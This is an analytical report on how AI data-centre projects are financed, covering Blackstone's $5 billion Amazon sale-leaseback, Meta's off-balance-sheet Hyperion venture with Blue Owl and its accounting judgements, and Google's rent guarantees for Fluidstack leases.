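Funds also buy finished data centres one at a time. *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026) describes Blue Owl's plan to buy a new data centre in northern Virginia that is let to Amazon, partly with $513 million of mortgage bonds. A listed REIT bidding for the same buildings has to offer sellers a good price and still leave enough income for its shareholders.

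### Blackstone's purchase from Amazon

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust is a listed REIT set up solely to buy finished, leased data centres. In May 2026 it raised $1.75 billion by selling 87.5 million shares at $20 each, according to Renaissance Capital (2026), a firm that follows new listings. The trust's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the total as $2 billion, probably because the banks took up an option to buy extra shares. The trust owned no buildings when it listed, so investors were relying on Blackstone to find some.

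Blackstone manages the trust for a yearly fee of 1 per cent of the trust's stock-market value, though it waived the fee for the first six months. The managers say this aligns their pay with the share price, but the fee also rises when the trust sells more shares, even if the price stays flat.

The first purchase, on 16 November 2026, was a sale and leaseback, in which an owner sells a building and immediately rents it from the buyer. secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), an automated summary of the trust's filing with the US securities regulator, gives the terms. The trust agreed to buy 75.1 per cent of two joint ventures that own 13 new buildings with 647 MW of IT capacity. The buildings are worth $5.0 billion including deal costs. Amazon rents all of them back under 12-year triple-net leases, with rent rising by 2.75 per cent a year,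 and can extend them twice, by ten years each time.

The price reflects a capitalisation rate, or cap rate (the first year's net rent divided by the price), of 7.0 per cent, so the buildings should bring in about $350 million in net rent in the first year. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services, guarantees the rent, according to the trust's presentation (Rojas, 2026, *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion*). S&P rates the parent company, Amazon, AA.

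The companies expect the sale to close before the end of 2026, and the ventures have a commitment to borrow half the price, $2.5 billion, when it does. The trust's 75.1 per cent share of the other half is $1.88 billion, and Amazon keeps a stake worth about $620 million. *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes the debt as new mortgages and gives the same figure for the trust's cash contribution.

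金融界's *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (2026) calculates that the trust is nearly $2 billion short, but leaves out the mortgages. It also puts Amazon's cash proceeds at $5 billion, but on the figures above Amazon should receive at most about $4.4 billion, roughly what it spends on capital projects in a week.

The buildings are powered shells. They cost $7.7 million per MW, about half as much as a complete new site, while Digital Realty's three data centres work out at $27 million per MW. Sources differ on how much of the site the Amazon ventures own. 金融界 lists cooling among the things Amazon sold, while Dina (2026), in *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*, says that the tenant fits out the buildings. The low price fits Dina's account better, as does the rent of about $540,000 per MW a year, compared with roughly $1.8 million at Digital Realty's buildings.

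In August the trust's managers had said that comparable deals were pricing at cap rates in the low to middle sixes. At 6.5 per cent, with the same rent, the whole portfolio would have cost about $385 million more, and the trust's 75.1 per cent share about $290 million more. Location probably explains part of the discount. Nine of the buildings are in northern Indiana, which the trust counts as part of greater Chicago, and four are in Mississippi. On the August call, the managers described a strategy of buying in the top markets. When an analyst asked whether they would go beyond those markets for a sale and leaseback, the chief executive, Nick Pell, said they were sticking to their criteria.

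The trust's shares had fallen to $15.35 by early November, 金融界 reports. With about 99 million shares, the company was valued at about $1.5 billion, less than the roughly $2 billion it held in cash, and it had no debt. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose by more than 9 per cent at one point but stayed below $20.

### Borrowing by a REIT and by a developer's vehicle

The trust aims to keep its debt at about 40 per cent of its assets over time, through mortgages on particular buildings and borrowing by the trust itself. It has an unused $1 billion credit line. A developer's vehicle, by contrast, borrows 85–95 per cent of the cost of a building that may not be built yet, and it has no other assets. The trust buys only once the building is finished and the rent has started, so it needs no fund to pay interest during construction. It can sell more shares when it is short of money, although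 selling them at $15 would dilute earlier investors who paid $20.

The difference in debt levels makes the trust's purchase look much safer than it is. The table compares the Amazon ventures with the hypothetical 100 MW data centre from the previous section, which borrowed at 8 per cent. The interest rate on the mortgages is assumed to be 6 per cent, the rate on Cipher's Stingray bonds.

| | Amazon ventures | 100 MW example |
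|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of price or cost | 50% | 85% |
| First year's rent as a share of debt | 14% | 15% |
| Length of lease | 12 years | 15 years |
| Coverage if the borrower pays only interest | 2.33 | 1.91 |
| Coverage if the rent repays all the debt during the lease | 1.17 in the first year | 1.31 |

About the same amount of rent backs each dollar of debt in both cases. The trust pays a price that is based on the rent and far exceeds a few years of the buildings' income, so borrowing even half of it creates a lot of debt relative to that income. If the debt were repaid in equal instalments over the 12 years, income would cover the first year's payments only 1.17 times, though rising rent would lift that to 1.58 times by the last year. Such mortgages often require little or no repayment of principal before they mature. If these require none, the ventures will still owe up to $2.5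 billion when the lease ends, or when the mortgages mature, if sooner.

The lenders are safer in other ways. They do not depend on anyone finishing a building, and an AA-rated company is far less likely to miss a payment than CoreWeave or Fluidstack.

The mortgages raise shareholders' return only while their interest rate is below the cap rate. At 6 per cent interest, the ventures would have $200 million left in the first year, an 8 per cent return on $2.5 billion of equity. At 8 per cent, they would have $150 million left, a 6 per cent return, which is less than they would earn with no debt. The trust would then pay its own running costs and Blackstone's fee out of this money. 金融界 warns that rent increases set in advance may not keep up if interest rates rise, and a REIT has to keep borrowing and refinancing because it cannot save up its profits.

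A REIT's duty to pay dividends can also conflict with its lenders' rights. If falling income triggered a cash trap in one of the mortgages, the trust would still have to count the trapped cash as taxable income. It might then have to borrow, or pay part of its dividend in shares, to meet the 90 per cent rule.

### What the buildings are worth when the leases end

Amazon's guaranteed rent starts at $350 million a year and grows by 2.75 per cent annually, for a total of about $4.9 billion over 12 years. That is slightly less than the buildings cost, so any profit for the buyers has to come from what the buildings are worth in 2038. The table gives the yearly return before debt and fees for four possible values.

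| Value after 12 years | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | slightly below zero |
| $2.5 billion | 4.9% |
| $5.0 billion | 8.0% |
| $6.9 billion | 9.75% |

The buildings would be worth $6.9 billion if Amazon renewed at the next step of the rent schedule, $485 million a year, and buyers still wanted a 7 per cent yield. If a new tenant replaced Amazon at half that rent and buyers wanted 9 per cent, they would be worth $2.7 billion, barely enough to repay the mortgages, on which the ventures had paid only interest.

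The buyers' return is roughly what Amazon pays for the money, around 8 per cent a year if the buildings keep their value. That is more than an AA-rated company would expect to pay on its bonds. In exchange, Amazon raises cash without selling bonds and passes on three-quarters of the risk that the buildings lose value.

The renewal terms favour Amazon, which can stay if market rents are higher than the rent in its lease and can leave or bargain if they are lower. 金融界 makes the same point about bargaining power and adds that few buyers would want single-tenant buildings outside the main markets if demand for AI fell short. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 by nearly 40 per cent, from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion.

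Moving out would be expensive for Amazon, which has to fit out the shells with plant and servers. But much of that equipment will be due for replacement by the time the lease ends in 2038, so leaving would cost least then.

The main argument that the buildings will keep their value is that electricity is scarce. High-voltage lines take about ten years to build in the United States, according to 金融界, and substations have queues of several years, so a site with 647 MW of working capacity should find a tenant as long as the grid is short of power. On the trust's August call, its managers put vacancy at about 1 per cent across American data-centre markets and 0.4 per cent in the markets they were targeting. These figures are for 2026 and come from a company that wants to sell shares, so they are weak evidence of what vacancy will be in Mississippi in 2038.

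Global Data Center Hub argues that the value after year 12 depends on the power contracts. A landlord that controls the electricity supply can offer it to the next tenant. If the utility's contract is with Amazon, the trust could be left with 13 empty shells and have to negotiate for power again, at the utility's price and with whatever delay it sets.

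## How did Meta finance a $27 billion campus without booking the debt?

Meta brought in outside money for Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, but kept the risk that the campus will lose value, whereas Amazon shed most of that risk on 13 buildings when it sold most of its stake in them. Meta can leave after four years, but if the campus is then worth less than an agreed sum, it has promised to make up the difference, up to a cap. This promise, called a residual value guarantee, helped set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). The guarantee adds to Meta's reported debt only if Meta judges that it will probably have to pay.

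### Who put in what

Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl formed a joint venture in October 2025 to build and own the campus. Blue Owl's funds own 80 per cent and Meta 20 per cent, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs (Meta, 2025). That sum covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network infrastructure, but not the servers. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives the campus's capacity as 2.064 GW, so the cost is about $13 million per MW, a normal price for a data centre without servers.

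Blue Owl's funds hold their share through an SPV called Beignet Investor LLC, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds. The bonds pay 6.58 per cent and mature in 2049, and S&P rates them A+. The bond manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them. Meta holds its 20 per cent of the joint venture separately, though some accounts call Beignet the joint venture.

Reports of Blue Owl's investment range from $3 billion to $7 billion. The lower figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article that Miller (2026) attached to *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, filed with Louisiana's utility regulator, and appears to be the money that Blue Owl's investors put at risk. The higher figure is the cash that Blue Owl's side paid into the venture at closing. According to Meta's announcement, bonds funded part of Blue Owl's capital, so adding the $7 billion to the $27.3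 billion of debt would count some of the money twice. If the investors put in $3 billion, Beignet raised about $30 billion, 90 per cent of it debt.

Beignet's share of the development costs is only $21.6 billion, which leaves almost $9 billion for other uses. Most of it probably pays interest during construction. Beignet receives no rent until 2029, and interest on the whole bond issue comes to $1.8 billion a year, or about $6.5 billion by June 2029. Fees and reserves would take some of the rest.

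Meta also received about $3 billion from the venture at closing. It had contributed land it already owned and the construction it had started. In a later deal, described below, Meta explained a similar payment as a way to bring the two owners' stakes to 80 and 20 per cent. If the same was true at Hyperion, Blue Owl's $7 billion bought 80 per cent and Meta's 20 per cent was worth $1.75 billion, so the venture must have valued Meta's contribution at about $4.75 billion and returned the excess. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, supports this reading, because it lists the stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025.

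The $3 billion payment to Meta looks like a refund of its spending beyond its 20 per cent share. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous online compilation, suggests instead that Meta contributed $2–3 billion and recovered its costs with cash left over. But if Meta had put in $2.5 billion and taken out $3 billion, it would have had no stake left.

### Five leases of four years

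Meta will rent the whole campus for an initial four years from June 2029 and can extend the leases four times, by four years each, to a total of 20 years. The last term would end in May 2049, when, according to MTS, the bonds mature.

Meta owes rent from June 2029 even if construction is late. It must also cover any costs above 105 per cent of the budget, so the venture bears only about the first $1.35 billion of any overrun. Hyperion's bondholders, unlike those at Lake Mariner and Ellendale, can rely on a rich tenant from the start, which helps explain why their bonds are investment grade.

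Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for the first term, about $3.1 billion a year. If the venture passes on 80 per cent of that, Beignet receives about $2.5 billion a year. Repaying $27.3 billion over 20 years in equal instalments at 6.58 per cent would also cost about $2.5 billion a year. The rent would barely cover the debt, a coverage ratio of about 1.0, although rent may rise in later terms or repayments may start small. MTS gives a ratio of 1.12, taken from a second-hand reconstruction of S&P's analysis. Both ratios are well below the 1.35 that CoreWeave's lenders required in August 2026, so the A+ rating must owe more to Meta's credit than to spare rent.

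If Meta stayed for 20 years, its rent would repay the whole debt, so Beignet would not need to refinance as Abernathy's vehicle will. The table shows estimates of how much Beignet would still owe at each date when Meta can leave, assuming equal instalments.

| Meta leaves in | Terms completed | Bonds still to repay |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | $24 billion |
| 2037 | 2 | $20 billion |
| 2041 | 3 | $15 billion |
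| 2045 | 4 | $9 billion |
| 2049 | 5 | nothing |

### The residual value guarantee

Meta and the venture have agreed a guaranteed sum for each building. These sums start at about $28 billion in total and fall over time. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it owes at most the difference between the guaranteed sum and the building's market value on that date.

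As an invented example, suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed sum is $24 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion. Meta pays the $9 billion difference, subject to the cap. If the campus is worth $24 billion or more, Meta pays nothing. If it is worthless, Meta pays $24 billion, the most it could owe under the guarantee.

According to the *Journal* article in Miller's filing, Beignet would sell the campus, repay its bondholders first and then pay Blue Owl. In the example, if Beignet owed bondholders $22 billion, the $15 billion from the sale and the $9 billion from Meta would repay them in full and leave $2 billion for Blue Owl, ignoring Meta's own 20 per cent share. The *Journal* reported that the guarantee is meant to cover Blue Owl's investment and a modest profit as well as the bonds. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, told the newspaper, "It's a fixed-income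 risk with an equity-like return."

Meta's guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, four years less than the bonds take to repay. Investors still have some protection in the last four years because of how the lease is structured. Meta can leave at the end of years 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the guarantee covers each of those dates. If Meta stays beyond year 16, it commits to a fifth four-year term, whose rent should repay the remaining bonds. Investors can therefore always rely on either Meta's rent or its guarantee, as long as the guaranteed sum stays above the debt. MTS reports, citing the JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest, that it does.

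The guarantee covers the venture's investors but not the local electricity company, Entergy Louisiana, which is building three gas plants for the campus with a capacity of 2,262 MW, originally estimated at $3.2 billion. Laidley LLC, the project company that Meta moved into the new structure, signed a 15-year electricity contract, but Entergy expects to write off the plants over 30 years. Miller, a lawyer for two non-profit groups, argued that other customers could end up paying for the plants if Meta left in 2033. She also questioned whether Entergy could still enforce a separate, capped guarantee that Meta gave as Laidley's parent. Beignet was registered on 20 August 2025, the day the regulator approved the plants.

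Miller's filing is an opponent's case and does not show that the guarantee has lapsed. A change of ownership does not normally cancel a guarantee already signed, and the 15-year contract still binds Laidley. It is unclear how much money Laidley would have available to pay Entergy if its only tenant had left and bondholders had the first claim on the campus.

### Three accounting judgements

The first judgement is about control. Under ASC 810, the American standard on consolidation, a company must include another entity's assets and debts in its own accounts if it controls that entity. A variable interest entity can be controlled by means other than votes, so it must be consolidated by its primary beneficiary. This is the party with both the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains.

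Meta's guarantee exposes it to significant losses, so whether it must book the debt depends on who controls the most important decisions. Meta concluded that these are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings, and that it does not have the power to direct them. Its 20 per cent stake is consistent with someone else choosing the next tenant or buyer, but doesn't settle the question by itself.

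One can object that remarketing matters only if Meta leaves. Until then, the venture's results depend on the campus being finished and run well, and Meta manages both the construction and the property. If Meta had consolidated the venture, it would probably have had to report billions more in debt. Adding all of Beignet's bonds would have raised the $58.7 billion of long-term debt on Meta's balance sheet in March 2026 by 46 per cent.

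The second judgement is about the length of the lease. Since public companies adopted the lease standard ASC 842 in 2019, even "operating" leases go on the balance sheet if they last more than a year. When the lease begins, the tenant records a liability equal to the present value of the rent it expects to pay. It includes renewals only if they are "reasonably certain", as IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains. Hyperion's lease begins in 2029, so Meta records no liability for the rent before then. At a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, it would then record about $11 billion for the first four years, compared with more than $27 billion of bonds.

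The label still affects how Meta reports the lease. One of the tests for an operating lease compares the property's value with the present value of the rent plus any residual value the tenant guarantees. With a hypothetical guarantee of $24 billion in 2033, that total would be about $30 billion. Companies commonly set the limit at 90 per cent of the property's value, so to pass, the finished campus would have to be worth over $33 billion, well above its cost. According to S&P, an independent appraisal has put the value far above the guaranteed sum, so Meta may pass comfortably, but the result would depend heavily on that appraisal.

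Meta's third judgement is that payments under the guarantee are not probable. It must record a liability only for probable payments, so it has recorded none. Appraisers will have to revisit the value of the campus for as long as the guarantee lasts, and a fall in the market could quickly change that judgement.

Under the tests for renewal and for the guarantee, Meta can leave both obligations off its balance sheet even when it will very likely owe one of them. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Meta renews in 2033, a 20 per cent chance that it leaves and owes a payment, and a 20 per cent chance that it leaves and owes nothing. Renewal is likely but not reasonably certain, and a guarantee payment is not probable, so Meta would record neither, despite an 80 per cent chance of owing billions beyond the first four years' rent.

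### The auditor and the rating agencies

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision not to consolidate the venture but listed it as a critical audit matter in Meta's 2025 annual report, calling the question of who was the primary beneficiary "especially challenging" to audit. The label was new for Meta that year, and a *Journal* headline called it a red flag. Two financial newsletters, deepquarry and McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, were more cautious. Auditors use the label for important matters that require difficult judgement, and it doesn't show whether the accounting is aggressive.

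Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had already named AI data centres as an area of difficult accounting judgement in December 2025. One issue they raised was whether a tenant involved in construction controls the building before the lease starts. That question is relevant to Hyperion because Meta is the construction manager there.

Rating agencies can add to a company's reported debt when they assess its credit, and the two largest disagreed about this deal. S&P assigned Meta no debt for the guarantee, citing "significant headroom" between the guaranteed sum and the appraised value, but said it could change its view. Moody's said in an opinion of 23 February 2026 that it might add debt to its own figures for companies with such leases. David Gonzales, a Moody's analyst, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

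S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, partly because of Meta's guarantee, but it did not count the guarantee as Meta's debt. The Information reports that S&P's analysts thought the project itself was fairly risky and that Meta's backing reduced the risk. The two treatments can be consistent, because a guarantee that Meta is unlikely to have to pay can still protect bondholders in a bad year. But S&P's case for leaving it out of Meta's debt rests on a valuation of an unfinished campus in a market where power is scarce. Beignet also hired S&P to rate the bonds, while Moody's had no such role.

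MTS reports that S&P will nevertheless include eight years of rent in Meta's adjusted debt when the leases begin. If so, S&P assumes at least one renewal, and its figure would be closer to $20 billion than to the $11 billion Meta is likely to report.

### Did Meta buy flexibility?

Beignet borrowed at 6.58 per cent when Meta's comparable bonds yielded 5.5 per cent. The difference adds about $300 million a year in interest at the start and nearly $5 billion over the life of the bonds. Meta pays this through its rent, along with Blue Owl's profit. One interpretation is that Meta is paying for the right to leave every four years, which could be useful if it needs less computing than it expects or wants a different kind of building.

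This interpretation has a weakness, because an owner can also leave by selling. Suppose Meta had borrowed the money itself, still owed $24 billion in 2033 and then sold the campus. The table compares this with the lease, using the same invented $24 billion guarantee and ignoring Meta's 20 per cent stake.

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Meta as tenant | Meta as owner |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | pays nothing | keeps $6 billion |
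| $24 billion | pays nothing | breaks even |
| $15 billion | pays $9 billion | loses $9 billion |
| Nothing | pays $24 billion | loses $24 billion |

The tenant does no better than the owner at any of these values, and it does worse when the campus is worth more than the guaranteed sum. That sum starts about $1 billion above the estimated cost of building the campus. Meta has therefore kept nearly all the risk of a fall in value for 16 years and given up most of any gain. Meta would not have to handle the sale, and the unpublished conditions on the guarantee might excuse it from paying in some cases, but neither benefit seems likely to be worth $300 million a year.

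Meta is also most likely to leave when leaving would cost most. As Miller points out, if Meta left because demand for AI had fallen, other companies would probably want less space too. Leaving is more likely to be cheap if Meta's own AI business has struggled while its rivals are still short of power. Meta's servers are another reason for it to stay. Equipment for a campus of this size would cost tens of billions of dollars, and much of what Meta installs in 2029 should still be working in 2033.

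The case that Hyperion is debt in substance is therefore stronger, at least until 2045. For the money it paid, Meta got a bond issue in another company's name and lower reported debt, in a month when it was also selling $30 billion of its own bonds. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements call this kind of financing "shadow borrowing". Bisnow's *4 Democratic Senators Call On Treasury Secretary To Probe Data Center Debt* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren went further in a letter asking the Treasury to investigate data-centre debt, arguing that such a vehicle "conceals the company’s true financial condition".

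Meta describes the Hyperion arrangement in a note to its accounts, so "conceals" is too strong. It puts its maximum possible loss at $45.99 billion, made up of its stake, the money it still has to contribute, the first term's rent and the full guarantee. Meta would lose that much only if it paid four years' rent and then left a campus that was worth nothing. Investors can use the note to add whatever amount they think reasonable to Meta's reported debt, although it gives only the guarantee's starting value, not how it falls over time.

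Meta can also afford the obligation. It held $81 billion in cash and marketable securities in March 2026 and generated $32 billion from operations that quarter. Hyperion's first term makes up about 7 per cent of the $183 billion in leases that Meta had signed but that had not yet begun. The method matters more for weaker companies. IFR names Oracle, then rated two notches above junk, as the hyperscaler for which Moody's approach could cause the most trouble.

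### Later deals

Meta used nearly the same structure with funds managed by BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas, in July 2026. The funds own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns 20 per cent, and the leases again run for four years with four options to extend. Meta contributes assets worth about $2.3 billion, the funds pay in $4.9 billion, and Meta gets back about $1 billion. That leaves Meta with $1.3 billion of a $6.2 billion venture. Meta also gives residual value guarantees.

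Meta repeated the method five months later, despite Moody's criticism. A vehicle named Sopaipilla Investor is to borrow $12.5 billion for BlackRock's side of the deal. S&P gave its bonds the same preliminary A+ rating as Beignet's, while Fitch expected to rate them AA−, one notch higher, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*.

Developers building for Oracle have used simpler leases. Vantage Data Centers arranged a $38 billion construction loan for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle has leased for 15 years, with OpenAI as the end user. The *Journal* reported that the loan cost about 6.4 per cent, almost two percentage points above the yield on comparable Oracle bonds. Meta's premium was smaller even though it can leave after four years, so lenders evidently charge extra for lending to a project vehicle whether or not the tenant can leave early. That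 makes it harder to attribute Meta's whole premium to its right to leave.

In Michigan, Blackstone and the developer Related Digital set up a vehicle to sell $14 billion of bonds for a 974 MW campus. Oracle's cloud subsidiary has leased all four buildings, and Oracle guarantees the leases. The rating agency KBRA (2026) gave the bonds a preliminary rating of BBB, four notches below Beignet's. The debt is about $14 million per MW, about the same as Hyperion's, so the lower rating probably reflects the tenant more than the amount borrowed.

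## What does an anchor tenant's guarantee promise, and what is it worth?

Oracle's guarantee of its subsidiary's rent helped the Michigan bonds reach an investment-grade rating. Young neoclouds usually have no such parent, so developers building for them look for an outside company to guarantee the rent. Google did this for Fluidstack's leases with two former bitcoin miners, TeraWulf and Cipher. Its guarantee protects against the tenant failing to pay, unlike Meta's residual value guarantee at Hyperion, which covers a fall in the campus's value.

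### Forms of credit support

A bankrupt tenant can escape most of the rent it promised to pay. American bankruptcy law lets the tenant reject the lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's worth or, if greater, 15 per cent of what remains on the lease, up to three years' worth. Fluidstack's leases at Lake Mariner are worth $6.7 billion over ten years. If Fluidstack went bankrupt just after they began, its landlord, TeraWulf, could claim only about $1 billion of the future rent, and would have to share whatever money was left with Fluidstack's other unsecured creditors. Courts generally do not apply this limit to a solvent guarantor, so a rich company's guarantee can be worth far more than the lease it supports.

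The table ranks the main forms of support by how surely each promised dollar reaches the landlord, starting with the weakest.

| Form of support | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's own lease | The tenant | Bankruptcy cancels most of the future rent |
| A supplier's promise to buy unsold capacity | A chip maker, which buys computing from the tenant | The landlord benefits only if the tenant keeps operating and pays its rent |
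| A parent guarantee | The tenant's parent company | The parent may be no stronger than the tenant |
| A third-party backstop | A richer outside company | Caps, conditions and a late start |
| A letter of credit or cash deposit | A bank that must pay on demand, or cash the landlord already holds | It usually covers only a few months' rent |

How much a promise is worth depends on who makes it, so a guarantee from a parent as rich as Amazon is worth more than a backstop from a financially weaker outside company.

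In March 2026, CoreWeave moved part of its space at Ellendale into a subsidiary's name and gave Applied Digital financial support for the leases. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* (2026) describes a $50 million letter of credit and "springing" guarantees from the parent, which take effect only if a stated event happens. If the rent is similar to Fluidstack's at Lake Mariner, about $1.8 million per MW a year, $50 million would cover about six weeks for the two Ellendale buildings involved, or ten weeks for the larger one alone.

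### What Google promised

Google backs $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's $6.7 billion in rent at Lake Mariner, according to Paul, Weiss, and $1.4 billion of about $3 billion at Barber Lake, according to Cipher Mining. Those sums are just under half the rent, but they equal the bonds sold by TeraWulf's vehicle for Lake Mariner and by Cipher's for Barber Lake. At Abernathy, Google backs $1.3 billion of a $9.5 billion lease, and the bond issue was also $1.3 billion. Google's support is therefore designed to repay the lenders, and it would not replace all the income the landlord expected.

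The rent can also grow faster than the guarantee. Cipher's lease at Barber Lake now runs for 20 years and is worth $9.1 billion (Griffith, 2026, *Cipher Digital Books First AI Lease Revenue*). A $1.4 billion guarantee would cover about 15 per cent of that.

TeraWulf published the form of its agreement with Google for the first two buildings in August 2025. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on its rent, the agreement works as follows:

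1. The landlord notifies Google, which has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do.
2. Google can pay the overdue rent and take over the lease as tenant.
3. Google can instead let the landlord end the lease and pay a termination fee, up to an amount set in a schedule. It can do this only after the first six years of the lease, or if the equipment installed could use less than half of the building's planned power.
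4. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can postpone the choice by paying the rent itself while the landlord pursues Fluidstack for the money.
5. If Google does nothing, silence counts as choosing the fee, or as taking over the lease if the fee is not available.

The six-year condition matters to current bondholders because their bonds mature in October 2030, before Google can use it. The first lease began in July 2026, so the condition is unavailable until July 2032. Until then, Google would have to become the tenant of any building that was at least half equipped. The rent would continue, which is better for bondholders than a one-off payment and an empty building. Whoever refinances the bonds in 2030 will have less certainty, because from 2032 Google could pay the fee and leave.

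Even if Google takes over the lease, it may not be committed for the full ten years. The takeover agreement gives Google a right to end the lease early, and TeraWulf's filing omits both the terms of that right and the schedule of fees. Investors in the bonds may have seen them, but the public cannot tell how long Google would have to stay or how much it would pay to leave.

According to TeraWulf's annual report, Google must pay the fee into an account agreed with the lenders, and a Google affiliate has unconditionally promised the bondholders' collateral agent that the payment will arrive. The lenders therefore do not have to rely on TeraWulf to collect the fee.

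In return for the fee, Google would receive a share of the landlord company equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site. If a 168 MW building cost $1.5 billion and Google paid a $1 billion fee, it would own two-thirds of a landlord with an empty building and much less debt. Google's loss would be the fee minus the value of that stake.

Fluidstack's largest customers also get some protection. If Google took over the lease, it would have to offer any customer using at least 200 MW continued access for up to 12 months at a commercially reasonable rent. Anthropic would probably qualify at Lake Mariner. After that period, Google could keep the space for itself. The guarantee would therefore cost Google little if Fluidstack failed while data centres were scarce, and most if it failed in a slump, when Google would have little use for the building.

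### When the promise does not apply

Most of Google's support is not yet in force, because it starts building by building as Fluidstack's leases begin. More than a year after TeraWulf sold its bonds in October 2025, only the smallest building, with about 42 of the 378 MW, had an active lease (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). TeraWulf expected to deliver the second building by the end of 2026 and the third by the end of March 2027.

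TeraWulf has guaranteed to fund the buildings to completion. Until the leases begin, bondholders also hold a pledge over the share rights that Google received for its support. That pledge is poor protection, because TeraWulf's shares would probably be worth very little if it could not finish its main project.

A long delay could also let the tenant leave. Fluidstack can reportedly end its TeraWulf lease if a building is more than 180 days late, though TeraWulf's filing omits the lease and so does not confirm the number of days. Under its agreement, Google owes money only if Fluidstack defaults or becomes insolvent. If Fluidstack instead used its right to leave a late building, Google would owe nothing, and its agreement would lapse unless it chose to take over the lease. TeraWulf could then honour its own guarantee, finish the building and still have no rent with which to pay bondholders.

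Other leases protect lenders better. At the Michigan campus leased to Oracle, rent starts on a fixed date and the tenant has limited rights to terminate. KBRA cited both terms in its rating, although it expects income to average only 1.14 times the debt payments.

Google may end its agreement if the landlord has made a seriously false statement and does not correct it within ten business days. The agreement also ends if the landlord transfers the lease to a company that is not a qualified data-centre operator and the lease is terminated as a result. Lenders who seized the building would therefore have to choose the new landlord carefully to keep Google's support.

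Rating agencies did not treat the TeraWulf bonds as Google's debt. Moody's rated them Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, both two notches below investment grade. Moody's *Case Study* counts Google's support among the things that steady the vehicle's cash flow, along with the lockbox, the reserve account and the required principal repayments. Investors still placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Fitch rated Cipher's bonds one notch lower, at BB−, citing "elevated completion risk", which Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025) attributes mainly to the aggressive construction timetable.

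### What investors charge for different tenants

On 28 September 2026, bonds for buildings let to Fluidstack with Google's backing paid an average spread of about 195 basis points over the benchmark, compared with about 400 for buildings let to CoreWeave and about 150 for buildings let to Amazon. On a $1 billion bond, Google's conditional promise therefore meant about $20 million a year less interest than a CoreWeave lease, and only about $4.5 million more than an Amazon lease.

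The tenant's credit explains only part of the gap, because some of the buildings are much closer to earning rent. Cipher recorded its first rent from Barber Lake in the third quarter of 2026, when TeraWulf's first Fluidstack lease also began. The CoreWeave building near Richmond, Virginia, will not open until 2027 or 2028.

Relative to debt, the Richmond bonds appear to be backed by about as much income as TeraWulf's Lake Mariner debt. TeraWulf expected to keep 85 per cent of its rent after running costs. For the three Lake Mariner buildings, that would be about $570 million a year, or 18 per cent of the $3.2 billion debt. CoreWeave's average rent at Richmond is also about 18 per cent of that project's debt, assuming that CoreWeave pays the running costs. Even so, the Richmond bonds yielded about 2.7 percentage points more than the average bond with the same BB− rating, according to 赵.

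The price of CoreWeave's credit also changes quickly. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that yields on bonds for buildings CoreWeave rents fell from 10 per cent in November 2025 to 7 per cent in June 2026. The Richmond bonds paid 9.25 per cent in September. The 205-basis-point gap on 28 September is therefore only a rough measure of what Google's support is worth. It could understate that value, since investors might charge more for Fluidstack alone than for CoreWeave, which is larger and has a credit rating.

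A bond with the same tenant and backer gives a better measure of the terms of a guarantee. Hut 8, another bitcoin miner, is building a 245 MW data centre for Fluidstack in Louisiana, and Google supports the rent for the full 15-year base term. In April 2026 Hut 8's vehicle sold $3.25 billion of bonds at 6.192 per cent, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026).

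| | TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | Hut 8, River Bend |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Interest rate | 7.75% | 6.192% |
| Rating | Ba2 / BB | BBB− |
| Debt per MW | $8.5 million | $13.3 million |
| Maturity | 2030 | 2042 |

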